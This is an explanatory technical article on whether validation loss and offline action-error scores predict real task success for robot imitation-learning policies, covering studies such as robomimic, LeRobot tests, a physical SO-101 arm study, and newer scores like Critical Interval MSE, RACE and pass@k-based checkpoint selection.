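Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation*, trained policies on recordings of people steering simulated arms. The study is usually known as robomimic, after its software. In the Square task, an arm picks up a square nut and fits it over a rod. In the Transport task, two arms together move a hammer from a closed container to a bin. An experienced operator recorded 200 demonstrations of each task, and the researchers tested checkpoints throughout training with 50 rollouts each.

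They first held out 10% of the demonstrations for validation. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss gave a policy 10% to 100% worse than the best one from the same run. To test whether a larger validation set would help, they then held out 30%. On Square, the best checkpoint succeeded in 80.7% of rollouts, while the one with the lowest validation loss succeeded in 2.7%. On Transport, the figures were 64.0% and 0.7%. All four figures are averages over three training runs.

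The figures for the best checkpoints are a little too high. Each is the highest of about 40 results, and with 50 rollouts per result, one was likely to score well by chance. Chance adds perhaps 10 or 15 points, much less than the 78-point gap on Square.

The lowest validation loss came early, between epochs 100 and 300. (An epoch here is a fixed number of training updates, and the runs behind the figures above lasted 2,000 epochs.) The success rate peaked much later, often while the loss was rising. Part of the rise may come from something in the loss that never reached the robot. These policies predict a mixture of bell curves over possible actions, including how wide each curve is. For a single curve with centre $\mu$ and width $\sigma$, the loss on a demonstrated action $a$ is

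$$\frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}+\ln\sigma+\text{constant}$$

Suppose the centre is off by 0.15. If the width shrinks from 0.10 to 0.05 during training, the loss (without the constant) rises from −1.2 to 1.5, although the centre hasn't moved. Mandlekar and colleagues replaced the learned widths with a tiny fixed value in rollouts, so a policy that grew overconfident would have a worse loss but move the arm in much the same way.

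Selecting by validation loss remained common practice. Hugging Face's *Is using a validation set useful for end-to-end learning in robotics?* (2024) points out that ACT's developers did it. This community test used LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library, to train Diffusion Policy to push a T-shaped block into position and ACT to pass a cube between two arms, both in simulation. The success rates below come from 500-rollout evaluations, averaged over three training runs.

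| Policy | Training steps | Validation loss | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy | 20,000 | 0.041 | 40% |
| Diffusion Policy | 50,000 | 0.097 | 63% |
| Diffusion Policy | 90,000 | 0.056 | 51% |
| ACT | 30,000 | 0.229 | 53% |
| ACT | 70,000 | 0.224 | 60% |
| ACT | 100,000 | 0.224 | 62% |

For Diffusion Policy, loss and success rate rose together and then fell together, so the worst of the three checkpoints had the lowest loss. For ACT, the loss barely changed while the success rate rose by 9 points. The squared error of the output actions predicted success no better than the loss did. ACT's error changed by 0.3% between 30,000 and 60,000 steps, while its success rate rose from 53% to 63%.

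### Accurate models and bad plans

A similar mismatch appears in robots that plan. In model-based reinforcement learning, a network called a dynamics model learns to predict the state $s'$ that follows when the robot takes action $a$ in state $s$. A planner then simulates action sequences in the model and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. Training makes the recorded outcomes as likely as possible under the model by maximising $\sum\log p_\theta(s'\mid s,a)$, which does not include the reward.

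Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the problem in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 1,000 models of a cart that balances a pole and 2,400 of a simulated running robot, then compared each model's likelihood with the reward achieved using it. When they measured likelihood on expert runs, models with higher likelihood tended to produce higher rewards. They found no clear trend on data that covered the whole range of states. A model can gain likelihood by better predicting states that a good controller never visits, but this does not increase the reward.

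They also took a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without hurting the likelihood. The reward fell to 98 and the likelihood improved slightly. This proves that a high likelihood can't guarantee a high reward, even on a task this simple. It doesn't show how common such models are, because ordinary training doesn't search for them.

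As a remedy, Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to training data near an expert's path. This helped when data was scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) surveys other remedies that researchers have proposed since.

### 82 checkpoints on a real arm

Cowling made the comparison on a physical SO-101 arm, using the ball task. He trained ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5 on 12, 25, 50, 100 and 200 demonstrations, with each smaller set contained in the next larger one. He trained most combinations of policy and set size two to four times, using the same demonstrations but different random seeds. Diffusion Policy appears twice in the results because he also trained it on a copy of the recordings with the idle seconds at the start removed. He scored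 82 checkpoints on the 25 held-out demonstrations and compared the scores with 930 rollouts.

The success counts below come from *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026), the companion study that describes the training and rollouts. The correlations are between action error on the held-out demonstrations and success rate, so a useful score should give a negative rho.

| Policy | Successes, 12 demonstrations | Successes, 200 demonstrations | Rho, all checkpoints | Rho expected from the number of demonstrations alone | Rho among checkpoints with the same demonstrations |
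|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 1 of 40 | 35 of 40 | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| π0.5 | 16 of 40 | 29 of 40 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| SmolVLA | 2 of 40 | 15 of 40 | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| Diffusion Policy, trimmed | 0 of 20 | 12 of 30 | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 0 of 20 | 2 of 20 | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

ACT's rho of −0.88 is weaker evidence for the offline score than it appears, because more demonstrations lower the error and raise the success rate. The two would be correlated even if the error held no other information. To estimate how strong that correlation would be, Cowling gave every checkpoint the average success rate for its policy and number of demonstrations, simulated rollouts at that rate, and recomputed rho. Over 5,000 repetitions, the typical simulated values were close to the observed ones, and all five observed values were inside the simulated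 range. Ranking the checkpoints by number of demonstrations alone would have worked about as well as ranking them by error.

The last column removes the effect of data by comparing each checkpoint only with others trained on the same demonstrations. None of these correlations differs detectably from zero.

For ACT and π0.5, this is weak evidence against the offline score. Their training runs differed in success on the robot by about as much as chance would produce, so there may have been no real difference to predict. Rollouts are also noisy. When Cowling ran the same checkpoint twice on the same ten ball placements, the two counts differed by 2 successes on average.

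SmolVLA is a better test because its runs did differ in rollouts. With 200 demonstrations, its four runs moved the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of 10 rollouts and succeeded in 1, 3, 4 and 7, but their action errors were within about 1% of each other.

Loss on the *training* demonstrations is misleading for comparing policies trained on different amounts of data, because a network fits 12 demonstrations almost perfectly and 200 less well. When Cowling scored every policy on the 12 demonstrations that all of them had trained on, higher loss correlated with more success, with a rho of +0.86 for ACT, +0.67 for SmolVLA and +0.51 for π0.5.

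### The reversed order across families

Among the five policies trained on 200 demonstrations each, those with higher action error tended to succeed more often (Spearman's rho = +0.90). The ranking from lowest to highest error would exactly match the ranking from least to most successful if one pair of neighbours were swapped. ACT had the highest error and the highest success rate, 88%. Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed recordings had the lowest error and succeeded in 10% of rollouts, and in only 3 of 110 across all amounts of data.

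The reversal arises partly because ACT's error covers 100 steps and Diffusion Policy's covers only 24. With only five items, a strong rho could also occur by chance.

SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison, since both scores cover 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had an error of 4.98 and a success rate of 38%, while π0.5 had an error of 5.11 and a success rate of 73%. Cowling counts this pair as another reversal. But the errors differ by less than 3%, which is close to a tie, so it seems safer to conclude that they did not predict the 35-point difference in success on the robot.

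### The arm that never starts

That 35-point difference comes almost entirely from rollouts in which the arm never left its rest pose. This happened in 94 of 200 rollouts of SmolVLA and 106 of 110 rollouts of the untrimmed Diffusion Policy, but never with ACT or π0.5. In these failed rollouts, the policy's commands typically stayed within 6 or 7 degrees of the rest pose, which rules out a jammed motor as the cause.

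The likely source is the way people record demonstrations. The operator typically waited 2.8 seconds before moving, and these idle stretches make up 17.4% of all frames. The demonstrator holds still in these frames, so a policy that would never leave the rest pose by itself gets them right. It can also predict good actions on the later frames, because there the recording shows an arm that a person has already moved. Only a few frames out of more than 500 capture the change from rest to motion. Mistakes on those frames hardly affect the average, but on the robot they can leave the arm at rest until time runs out. Driving researchers had already seen the same problem in cars that stop and don't set off again.

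Adding more held-out demonstrations wouldn't help, because the demonstrator moved in every one. Cowling suggests a separate offline check that gives the policy the opening frames of each recording and measures whether its predicted actions would move the arm within a second. He hasn't yet tested whether this check predicts how often the arm starts moving.

To test the explanation, Cowling cut the idle opening from every demonstration and retrained Diffusion Policy. Four of the retrained policies had untrimmed counterparts with the same demonstrations and random seed. These four succeeded in 34 of 70 rollouts, compared with 2 of 40 for their counterparts. Across all the trimmed policies, the arm started moving in 90% of rollouts, up from 4% before trimming.

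Despite this improvement, the action error on held-out demonstrations rose slightly. The two error figures aren't strictly comparable, though, because trimming also removed the easy idle frames from the held-out set.

Cowling tested most of the trimmed and untrimmed policies on different days, so the rig might have changed in between. As a control, he retrained an untrimmed policy and ran it alongside the trimmed ones. It failed to start in 9 of 10 rollouts, so a change in the rig is an unlikely explanation.

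Idle frames in the training data don't always freeze the arm. Two policies that Cowling trained on untrimmed data with a running average of the weights started moving in 12 of 20 rollouts, compared with 2 of 20 for their counterparts without averaging. Action error differed by at most 1.5% within such pairs. The difference in starts might come from averaging or from ordinary variation between training runs, and two pairs are too few to tell.

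It is also unclear why the still periods at the start of the recordings froze only some policies. How far ahead each policy predicts does not fully explain it. Diffusion Policy predicts 48 steps at a time and SmolVLA 50, or about 1.6 seconds, so at the start of most recordings they are trained to copy only holding still. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, long enough to include the first movement. But π0.5 also predicts 50 steps, and it never froze, although Cowling trained it on the same untrimmed recordings.

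### Rollouts in which the arm moved

The offline score correlates much more strongly with success when motionless rollouts are excluded. Across SmolVLA's 20 checkpoints, action error had a rho of only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success among the rollouts that did start. Among those rollouts, SmolVLA's success rate rises from 11% with 12 demonstrations to 71% with 200, close to π0.5's 73%. Cowling therefore recommends reporting how often the arm starts separately from how often it succeeds after starting.

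The −0.81 correlation has the same weakness as those in the table, because it includes checkpoints trained on anything from 12 to 200 demonstrations. Error falls and skill rises as data is added, but this doesn't show that error can be used to pick the better of two SmolVLA policies trained on the same recordings. RACE and Critical Interval MSE are attempts to make the score itself more selective. Critical Interval MSE counts only the critical parts of a task.

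### Light and ball position

Held-out demonstrations also share the conditions of the training recordings. Cowling ran five untrimmed Diffusion Policy checkpoints and five SmolVLA checkpoints in the room's ordinary dim light, then again in light close to that of the recordings. Each policy had 50 rollouts in each light.

| Policy | Started, dim | Started, bright | Succeeded, dim | Succeeded, bright |
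|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Policy, untrimmed | 2 | 16 | 2 | 8 |
| SmolVLA | 32 | 36 | 15 | 10 |

Brighter light helped Diffusion Policy start, though much less than trimming did. It barely changed how often SmolVLA started, and SmolVLA's drop in successes could be due to chance. The dim room therefore explains some of Diffusion Policy's failures but not SmolVLA's. No score on the held-out recordings could have reflected this effect, because they were as bright as the training recordings.

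Ball position may matter as well. Cowling used the front camera to locate every ball in the recordings and at the ten test placements. The two hardest placements, with success rates of 22% and 25%, were 60 mm and 38 mm from the nearest green ball in the 12-demonstration set. The easiest, at 45%, was 9 mm away. Over all ten placements, rho between distance and success was −0.63.

The relation with distance to the nearest training ball is suggestive, but it is weaker when only policies trained on the same number of demonstrations are compared. It disappears at 200 demonstrations, when every test ball was within about 10 mm of a training ball. The hardest placement was also partly out of the camera's view, which would make it difficult at any distance from the training balls.

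### Why diffusion loss rises while the actions improve

Cowling's training curves reproduce the LeRobot result for Diffusion Policy and show it for SmolVLA too. He scored ten intermediate checkpoints from each of 70 training runs. For both policies and every amount of data, validation loss was lowest at the first checkpoint and rose from there. Over the same period, action error fell when there were many demonstrations and stayed roughly level when there were few.

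Cowling explains this by memorisation. A diffusion policy trained for a long time on a small dataset behaves much like a lookup table. Given a corrupted chunk, the network pulls it towards some chunk that it saw in training. The right answer for a held-out frame is close to one of those chunks but not identical, and the loss can punish this small difference heavily. If $\hat a_t$ is the clean chunk implied by the network's noise estimate, the definition of the corrupted chunk gives

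$$\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta\rVert^2=\frac{\bar\alpha_t}{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\lVert a-\hat a_t\rVert^2$$

For a half-corrupted chunk, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.5$, the multiplier is 1. For a lightly corrupted one, with $\bar\alpha_t=0.99$, it is 99.

In an invented example with a single joint, the demonstrator's action was 0.30. Early in training, the network has learned that real movements are smooth, so it can clean up a lightly corrupted chunk to within 0.03. Its loss at that noise level is 99 × 0.03², or about 0.09. But when it starts from pure noise, as it must on the robot, it outputs 0.45, an error of 0.15. Late in training, it returns a memorised 0.20 at every noise level. Its loss on the lightly corrupted chunk is now 99 × 0.10², or about 0.99, eleven times higher than before, but the error in the action sent to the robot has fallen to 0.10.

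Stopping at the lowest validation loss would have ended every Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA run a tenth of the way through, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. ACT doesn't have this problem, because its loss measures action error. ACT's action error levelled off after 20,000 to 40,000 of its 100,000 training steps.

Cowling concludes that action error is a good guide to when to stop training. He has less evidence for this than for the rest of the study, because he ran only the final checkpoints on the robot. In the LeRobot test, ACT's success rate in simulation kept rising after its loss had flattened, so a policy stopped at the plateau might succeed less often than one trained for longer.

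A flat *training* loss was misleading in the companion study. Cowling first adapted π0.5 with LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. In a pilot run, the training loss was flat from about step 4,000 to step 12,000, so he settled on 6,000 steps. The resulting policies succeeded in 4 of 110 rollouts. He then trained all the weights of the action expert, the part of the network that produces the movements, with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Those policies, which are the ones in the table of correlations, succeeded in 130 of 200 rollouts. Raising the LoRA learning rate tenfold took one policy from 0 to 5 successes in 10, which suggests that the loss had levelled off at a poor solution.

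### How far the results from one arm reach

All 930 rollouts come from one task, one arm and one laboratory, and the operator who scored them knew which policy was running. Cowling calls the work a detailed case study, not a general law. A task on which policies usually fail in a different way could give quite different correlations. For example, if the demonstrators had started moving immediately, Diffusion Policy might not have come last.

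Most checkpoints had only ten rollouts, so results from a single checkpoint are weak evidence, and the firmer findings come from pooled counts such as 3 of 110. Cowling also tested the policies under somewhat different conditions, with ACT at 223 to 394 lux and π0.5 at 117 to 209 lux, on different days.

Every policy trained for the same number of steps regardless of how many demonstrations it had, so ACT went through its data 130 times with 12 demonstrations but about 8 times with 200. Longer training on the larger sets might have changed both the errors and the success rates, particularly for π0.5, which went through the 200 demonstrations about twice.

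### Laboratories that find loss tracks success

Some robot laboratories with far more data report that validation loss is a good guide to task success. In *EgoScale*, Zheng, Niu and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA trained versions of a policy on up to 20,000 hours of video from head-worn cameras to predict the wearer's wrist and finger movements. They then trained each version further on robot demonstrations of five tasks for a two-armed robot with human-like hands, including rolling up a shirt and drawing liquid into a syringe. Increasing the amount of video from 1,000 to 20,000 hours raised the average completion score, which gives partial credit, from 0.30 to 0.71.

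The validation loss on held-out human video fell over the same range, and fitted the line

$$L=0.024-0.003\,\ln D$$

with an $R^2$ of 0.9983. ($D$ has to be in thousands of hours. The paper defines it as hours, but the loss would then be negative beyond about 3,000 hours.) Each doubling of the data lowers the loss by about 0.002. The very high $R^2$ describes how well the hours of video predict the *loss*. It isn't a correlation between loss and success, although both did improve steadily as data was added.

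Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *UniWAM*, found a similar result for a policy that also learns to generate video of what happens next. As they increased the robot data from 250 to 5,000 hours, average task completion rose from 0.35 to 0.67. The validation loss again fell in proportion to the logarithm of the data, with an $R^2$ of about 0.983. They write that the loss closely tracks performance on real robots, but the success rates they plot beside it come from RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark.

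A third laboratory fitted a curve to the loss without comparing it with success. Astribot's *Mind to Hand* (2025) studies what happens when training repeats a limited set of recordings. Its formula, borrowed from research on language models, is

$$L=\frac{B}{D'^{\,\beta}}+E,\qquad D'=U+U R^*\left(1-e^{-R/R^*}\right)$$

Here $U$ is the amount of distinct data, $R$ the number of repetitions, and $R^*$ a fitted constant that sets how quickly repetition loses its value. $B$, $\beta$ and $E$ are also constants. The effective amount of data $D'$ never exceeds $U(1+R^*)$, however often training repeats the data. The formula predicted the measured losses closely.

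Astribot also scored its policies on held-out images with altered lighting and viewpoints. The loss on these images was much higher unless the training images had been varied too. Cowling might have foreseen the problem with the dim room by running a check like this, though nobody has shown that it predicts task success.

These findings conflict with Cowling's less than they seem to. Zheng and colleagues use "validation loss" to mean the error of the actions the policy outputs, averaged over 16 samples, not the flow-matching loss used in training. Cowling also found that action error fell with more data for every policy. And the scaling comparisons keep the network design fixed and vary the amount of data, so the extra hours of data may explain both the falling loss and the rising success rate, as they did within each of Cowling's policy families.

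The loss can still be very useful to a laboratory deciding whether to pay for another 10,000 hours of video, and in Zheng and colleagues' case the laboratory could use it before running a robot. To choose between finished policies, the laboratory would need to know whether, of two policies trained on the same hours, the one with the lower loss performs better. Cowling's training runs on identical demonstrations are a small test of this, and the policy with the lower error was not reliably the better one.

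## Offline scores designed to predict success

Average action error weights all frames and directions of error equally, and it does not measure how a mistake would affect the rest of the run. Researchers have tried to design offline scores without these faults, and most of the results date from 2026.

Hussenot, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Imitation Learning*, studied how a lab should choose settings such as the learning rate when it has demonstrations but no reward. They trained more than 10,000 simulated agents on nine tasks, including walking, opening a door and hammering a nail. They then modeled a researcher who tries 25 random combinations of settings, keeps the one that scores best on a substitute measure, and only afterwards learns its true reward. The best substitute compared the states the agent visited with those in the demonstrations, and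 choosing by it gave about as much reward as the demonstrator earned. Choosing by action error on recorded states did worse.

But comparing states requires running every candidate, for 10 episodes each in this study, and on a real arm a person watching those runs could count the successes directly.

### Errors in the wrong direction

*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) compared policies that produce an action by flow matching with policies that output it directly. On a simulated task requiring precise insertion, the flow policies succeeded 78% of the time and the direct ones 58%, although both used the same networks and had about the same validation loss.

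To find out what differed, Pan and colleagues nudged the simulated robot off the demonstrated path and examined what each policy did there. At each of these states they gathered the expert's actions from nearby states into a matrix $A$, and measured the part of the policy's action $a$ that those actions can't account for:

$$\text{off-manifold norm}=\lVert a-P_A\,a\rVert_2$$

Here $P_A\,a$ is the closest match to $a$ that can be made by scaling and adding the expert's actions. Suppose that every expert action near a hole moves a peg straight down, at varying speeds. A policy that moves the peg down 2 mm and sideways 0.5 mm then has a norm of 0.5 mm, whatever the expert's speed. The flow policies had lower norms than the direct ones.

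However, the formula also gives a norm of zero to a policy that pulls the peg straight up, because the scaling factors can be negative. Pan and colleagues say they can't yet explain why flow policies stay closer to the expert's directions, and they offer only a conjecture about why this helps.

### Scoring only the critical moments

*Critical Interval MSE* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the usual mean squared error (MSE) but changes which frames count. An AI agent that can interpret video follows the same instructions for every task, marking the intervals in each held-out demonstration that decide whether the task succeeds. An interval starts about 5 cm before the robot deliberately touches something, or about 10 cm before a precise placement, and ends once the contact or placement is complete. Visibly risky handling also counts, but free movement and waiting don't. If the demonstrator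 needed several attempts at the same step, the agent marks only the last.

The score then imitates how the robot executes its predictions. Many robots don't carry out each action chunk as predicted, but average what the last few chunks predicted for the same moment, which engineers call temporal ensembling. If $f(o_t)_i$ is action $i$ of the chunk predicted from observation $o_t$, the averaged action is

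$$\hat a_{t,i}=\frac1H\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}f(o_{t-h})_{i+h}$$

with $H=8$ in the simulated tests. Finally, the score tolerates small differences in timing through a method called dynamic time warping:

$$\ell_t=\min_{P}\ \frac1{|P|}\sum_{(p,q)\in P}\lVert\hat a_{t,p}-a_{t,q}\rVert^2,\qquad |p-q|\le w$$

$P$ pairs the predicted actions with the demonstrated ones in order, and $w$ limits how many steps apart paired actions can be. With $w=1$, the value used in simulation, closing the gripper one step late adds very little error. Critical Interval MSE is the median of $\ell_t$ over all critical frames. The median does not depend on how large the worst errors are, so a policy that is usually accurate but sometimes far off can still score well.

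Huang and colleagues tested the score on 27 simulated checkpoints, each with 240 rollouts across 12 tasks. Its rank correlation with success was −0.87, compared with −0.61 for raw error (here the median over all frames, without the other changes). The gain varied a lot with what differed between the checkpoints:

| What differed | Checkpoints | Rho, raw error | Rho, Critical Interval MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
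| Policy design | 3 | −0.50 | −1.00 |
| Amount of training data | 5 | +0.90 | −0.70 |
| Number of training steps | 5 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| LoRA settings | 6 | −0.77 | −0.94 |
| Size of the network that outputs actions | 5 | −0.70 | −0.70 |
| Pretrained vision-language model | 4 | −0.40 | −1.00 |

When the amount of data varied, raw error put the policies almost exactly in the wrong order. It rose by 8% between the policy trained on 20% of the data and the one trained on all of it, while the success rate rose from 10.8% to 18.8%. (Cowling's action errors fell with more data, so this reversal isn't universal.)

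The −0.70 also calls for caution. The four policies trained on at least 40% of the data have critical-interval scores within 0.7% of one another and success rates between 17.5% and 20.0%, a difference too small to resolve with 240 rollouts. The real improvement over raw error is that the policy trained on the least data now ranks worst of the five instead of best.

A lab choosing from all 27 policies by lowest raw error would have picked that same policy, with its 10.8% success rate. If the lab had used Critical Interval MSE instead, it would have picked a version of π0.5 that succeeded in 53.3% of rollouts, the highest rate in the study.

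Most of the gain came from the choice of frames. Restricting raw error to the critical intervals changed rho from −0.61 to −0.78, while temporal ensembling alone changed it to −0.67 and time warping alone to −0.68. Shifting the intervals by up to 40% of their length made little difference, so they needn't be marked exactly. The gain didn't come from critical movements being small, since adjusting raw error for the size of the actions left the correlation at +0.90 when the amount of data varied.

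The tests on a real arm were much smaller, with four policies in each comparison. For pouring water and putting a computer mouse on its pad, Critical Interval MSE ranked the policies at least as well as raw error in all four comparisons. For unplugging a charger in unfamiliar environments, both had a rho of +0.40, meaning that policies with higher error tended to succeed more often. In that task and in folding a towel, different people recorded the validation demonstrations and the training data, so a policy could score badly just for moving like the people it learned from. In simulation with new backgrounds and table textures, Critical Interval MSE also did no better than raw error, with a rho of −0.66 compared with −0.68.

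### Tolerances that depend on the situation

Critical Interval MSE either counts a frame or drops it, and a missed grasp doesn't change how later frames count. RACE, the score from Kim and colleagues, gives every frame its own tolerance and carries the damage from a large mistake forward. It needs a set of recorded successes, and scores a policy on each recording as follows:

1. For each frame, find the $k$ most similar frames in the recordings, judged by image features and joint positions, and measure how much the actions in those frames differ from each other. A chosen quantile of these differences is the tolerance $\eta_t$. It is tight where successful runs agree, as in a fine placement, and loose where they vary.
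2. Measure the distance $\delta_t$ between the policy's action chunk and the recorded one. To stop a brief but serious error from being averaged away, use only the larger half of the distances within the chunk.
3. Turn the distance into a score, $p_t=\exp(-\max(\delta_t/\eta_t-1,\,0))$. Anything within the tolerance scores 1, so copying more closely than that earns nothing extra.
4. Multiply the scores through time and average the running product:

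$$C_t=p_1p_2\cdots p_t,\qquad S=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}C_t$$

If an action has parts in different units, such as translation and rotation, RACE scores each part separately and combines the scores so that the lowest has the most influence.

Suppose two policies for the ball arm each have five steps to copy. The numbers are invented, with tolerances and errors in millimetres.

| Step | Tolerance | Error, A | Score, A | Product, A | Error, B | Score, B | Product, B |
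|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Grasp | 5 | 15 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| Lift | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Carry | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.45 |
| Release | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 12 | 0.82 | 0.37 |
| **Average** | | **3.8** | **0.83** | **0.31** | **10.8** | **0.82** | **0.57** |

Policy A closes the gripper 15 mm off centre, misses the 29 mm ball, and then copies the rest of the motion almost perfectly with an empty gripper. Policy B is slightly off throughout but delivers the ball. A scores much better than B on average error and slightly better on the average of the step scores. B scores better on the running product, because that measure gives little weight to A's accuracy after the missed grasp.

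RACE can score a policy too highly when its mistake comes late in the task. If A made its one bad mistake at the release instead, with the same tight tolerance, its running product would stay at 1 for four steps and average 0.83. That is well above B's 0.57, though the ball would land outside the basket. The steps before the mistake still raise A's RACE score, whereas a success rate would count the whole attempt as a failure.

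### How well RACE ranks checkpoints

Kim and colleagues trained policies for eight simulated two-armed tasks, with ten training runs per task, 12 checkpoints per run and 200 rollouts per checkpoint. All the candidates in a ranking came from one run, so differences in the amount of data could not produce the correlation. They reversed the sign of losses and errors, so a positive rho is good for every score here. Each score used ten successful recordings, from one of three sources:

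| Source of the recordings | RACE | Validation loss | Action error | Off-manifold norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 | −0.22 | 0.60 |
| Successful rollouts of a separately trained policy | 0.79 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.53 |
| The same, with noise added to the actions | 0.78 | −0.47 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

RACE's lead in average rho, 0.83 to validation loss's 0.52, comes entirely from two of the eight tasks. On sorting cans and making coffee, validation loss had rhos of −0.89 and −0.40, while RACE had 0.82 and 0.59. On the other six, validation loss averaged 0.91 and RACE 0.87, and validation loss was clearly better on clearing up a drawer, at 0.97 to 0.64. The main argument for RACE with held-out demonstrations is therefore that it never failed badly, which is very useful to a lab that can't tell in advance whether validation loss will work on its task.

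When the recordings came from another policy, validation loss became useless or misleading. It measures agreement with whoever made the recordings, and a checkpoint that gets better at copying its own demonstrators may agree less with a different controller. RACE's tolerances seem to allow for much of this difference. However, the rollout figures may contain an error, because RACE's published results on the can and drawer tasks are identical to three decimals, and so are the off-manifold norm's.

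These results also depend on settings chosen separately for each task, including the number of similar frames and the quantile. With shared settings, RACE's average rho over tasks and sources fell from 0.80 to 0.69. A lab with a new task and no rollouts can't tune the settings for that task, so 0.69 is probably the fairer expectation. It is still higher than the off-manifold norm's average of 0.48.

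Kim and colleagues removed parts of the method on four of the tasks to see which parts mattered. Replacing the running product with a plain average lowered rho from 0.76 to 0.63. Using the same tolerance in every situation lowered it to 0.42, so the varying tolerances contributed more than the multiplication.

They also tested directly whether equal errors can have unequal consequences. They added mild noise to all the actions of one trained box-closing policy, then separately added strong noise only while the robot was aligning the lid. They matched the two versions on average error. Over 50 scenes, the mild noise lowered the success rate by 4 percentage points and the concentrated noise lowered it by 40. Action error got worse by about 2.5% in both cases, while RACE fell by 1.4% with the mild noise and by 53% with the concentrated noise.

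The real-robot test was large for this field, with six tasks, ten checkpoints per task and 30 rollouts per checkpoint, or 1,800 rollouts in all. On the three tasks that used Diffusion Policy, validation loss and action error ranked the checkpoints in roughly the reverse order of their success rates, while RACE's ranking agreed with the success rates. For placing an apple in a bowl, RACE's rho was 0.83, and adding successful rollouts from the final checkpoint to the recordings raised it to 0.92. On the three tasks that used π0.5, the ordinary scores did moderately well and RACE did better. As in simulation, Kim and colleagues chose RACE's settings for each task.

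RACE leaves out commands to open or close the gripper, which affects all six of these tasks. A policy that followed the recorded path exactly but never closed its gripper would get a perfect score.

### Checkpoints for further training

Many labs now train a policy on demonstrations and then improve it with reinforcement learning or more demonstrations. In *Beyond Validation Loss*, Sun, Simchowitz and Song (2026) asked which checkpoint is the best starting point for that later stage. The checkpoint with the highest success rate may not be the best, because it may no longer succeed at all from some starting situations.

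They measured this with pass@$k$, which language-model researchers use for programming problems. From each starting situation $c$, the policy gets $k$ independent attempts, and it passes if at least one succeeds. If $q(c)$ is its chance of success in a single attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb E_c\left[1-(1-q(c))^k\right]$$

Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, which Sun and colleagues call reliability. With a large $k$, pass@$k$ shows from how many starting situations success is still within reach, which they call coverage. (The attempts differ only because the policy starts each action from fresh random noise. A deterministic policy in a deterministic simulator would gain nothing from a second try.)

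In a hypothetical task with two starting situations, an early checkpoint succeeds half the time from each, while a later one succeeds every time from the first but 10% of the time from the second.

| Checkpoint | Chance, start 1 | Chance, start 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Late | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.78 |

The average has risen by 5 points, but all eight attempts from the second situation now fail 43% of the time, up from almost never. Extra attempts add nothing where success is already certain, so pass@8 depends mainly on the hardest situations.

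On a simulated threading task, Sun and colleagues ran every checkpoint 32 times from each of 500 starting situations. Late in training, the policy succeeded often from more of these situations than before, but it also failed all 32 times from more of them. Across five simulated tasks and a larger set of kitchen chores, pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, peaked earlier in training for larger $k$.

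Sun and colleagues trace the loss of coverage to memorisation. When they trained two policies on separate sets of 200 demonstrations, the policies' predictions for new observations grew more alike at first, then diverged as each moved towards its own training data. The damage was mostly in the last denoising steps. When they ran a late checkpoint with an earlier checkpoint's weights for the final two of ten steps, it recovered most of the earlier checkpoint's advantage on pass@10, but its pass@1 fell. Memorisation looked harmless in Cowling's runs, where average action error didn't rise, but these results suggest that it may do harm that average error doesn't show.

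### Balancing coverage and reliability offline

Pass@$k$ takes thousands of rollouts from matched starting situations, which is impractical on a real arm. An offline alternative is to sample $k$ actions at each held-out observation and keep only the error of the best one. This score favours checkpoints from too early in training, because one good sample is enough for a low error, but the robot needs good actions throughout a rollout.

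Sun and colleagues' rule uses the whole spread of errors. At each held-out observation, the policy produces many actions, and the rule sorts them by their squared distance from the demonstrated one. Let $\bar Q_\tau(u)$ be the error at quantile $u$ for checkpoint $\tau$, averaged over observations. The low quantiles describe the policy's luckier actions and stand for coverage, while the high quantiles describe its worse ones and stand for reliability. The rule rescales each quantile so that the best checkpoint gets 0 and the worst gets 1:

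$$r_\tau(u)=\frac{\log\bar Q_\tau(u)-\min_s\log\bar Q_s(u)}{\max_s\log\bar Q_s(u)-\min_s\log\bar Q_s(u)}$$

Averaging $r_\tau(u)$ over the quantiles below one half gives $r_{\text{cov}}$, and averaging over those above it gives $r_{\text{rel}}$. The chosen checkpoint is the one whose worse side is least bad:

$$\tau^\star=\arg\min_\tau\ \max\{r_{\text{cov}}(\tau),\,r_{\text{rel}}(\tau)\}$$

If an early checkpoint has values of 0.1 and 0.9, a middle one 0.3 and 0.4, and a late one 0.8 and 0.1, the rule chooses the middle one. On the threading task, it chose epoch 350 of 800, the same checkpoint Sun and colleagues would have chosen by applying a similar rule to the actual pass@$k$ results.

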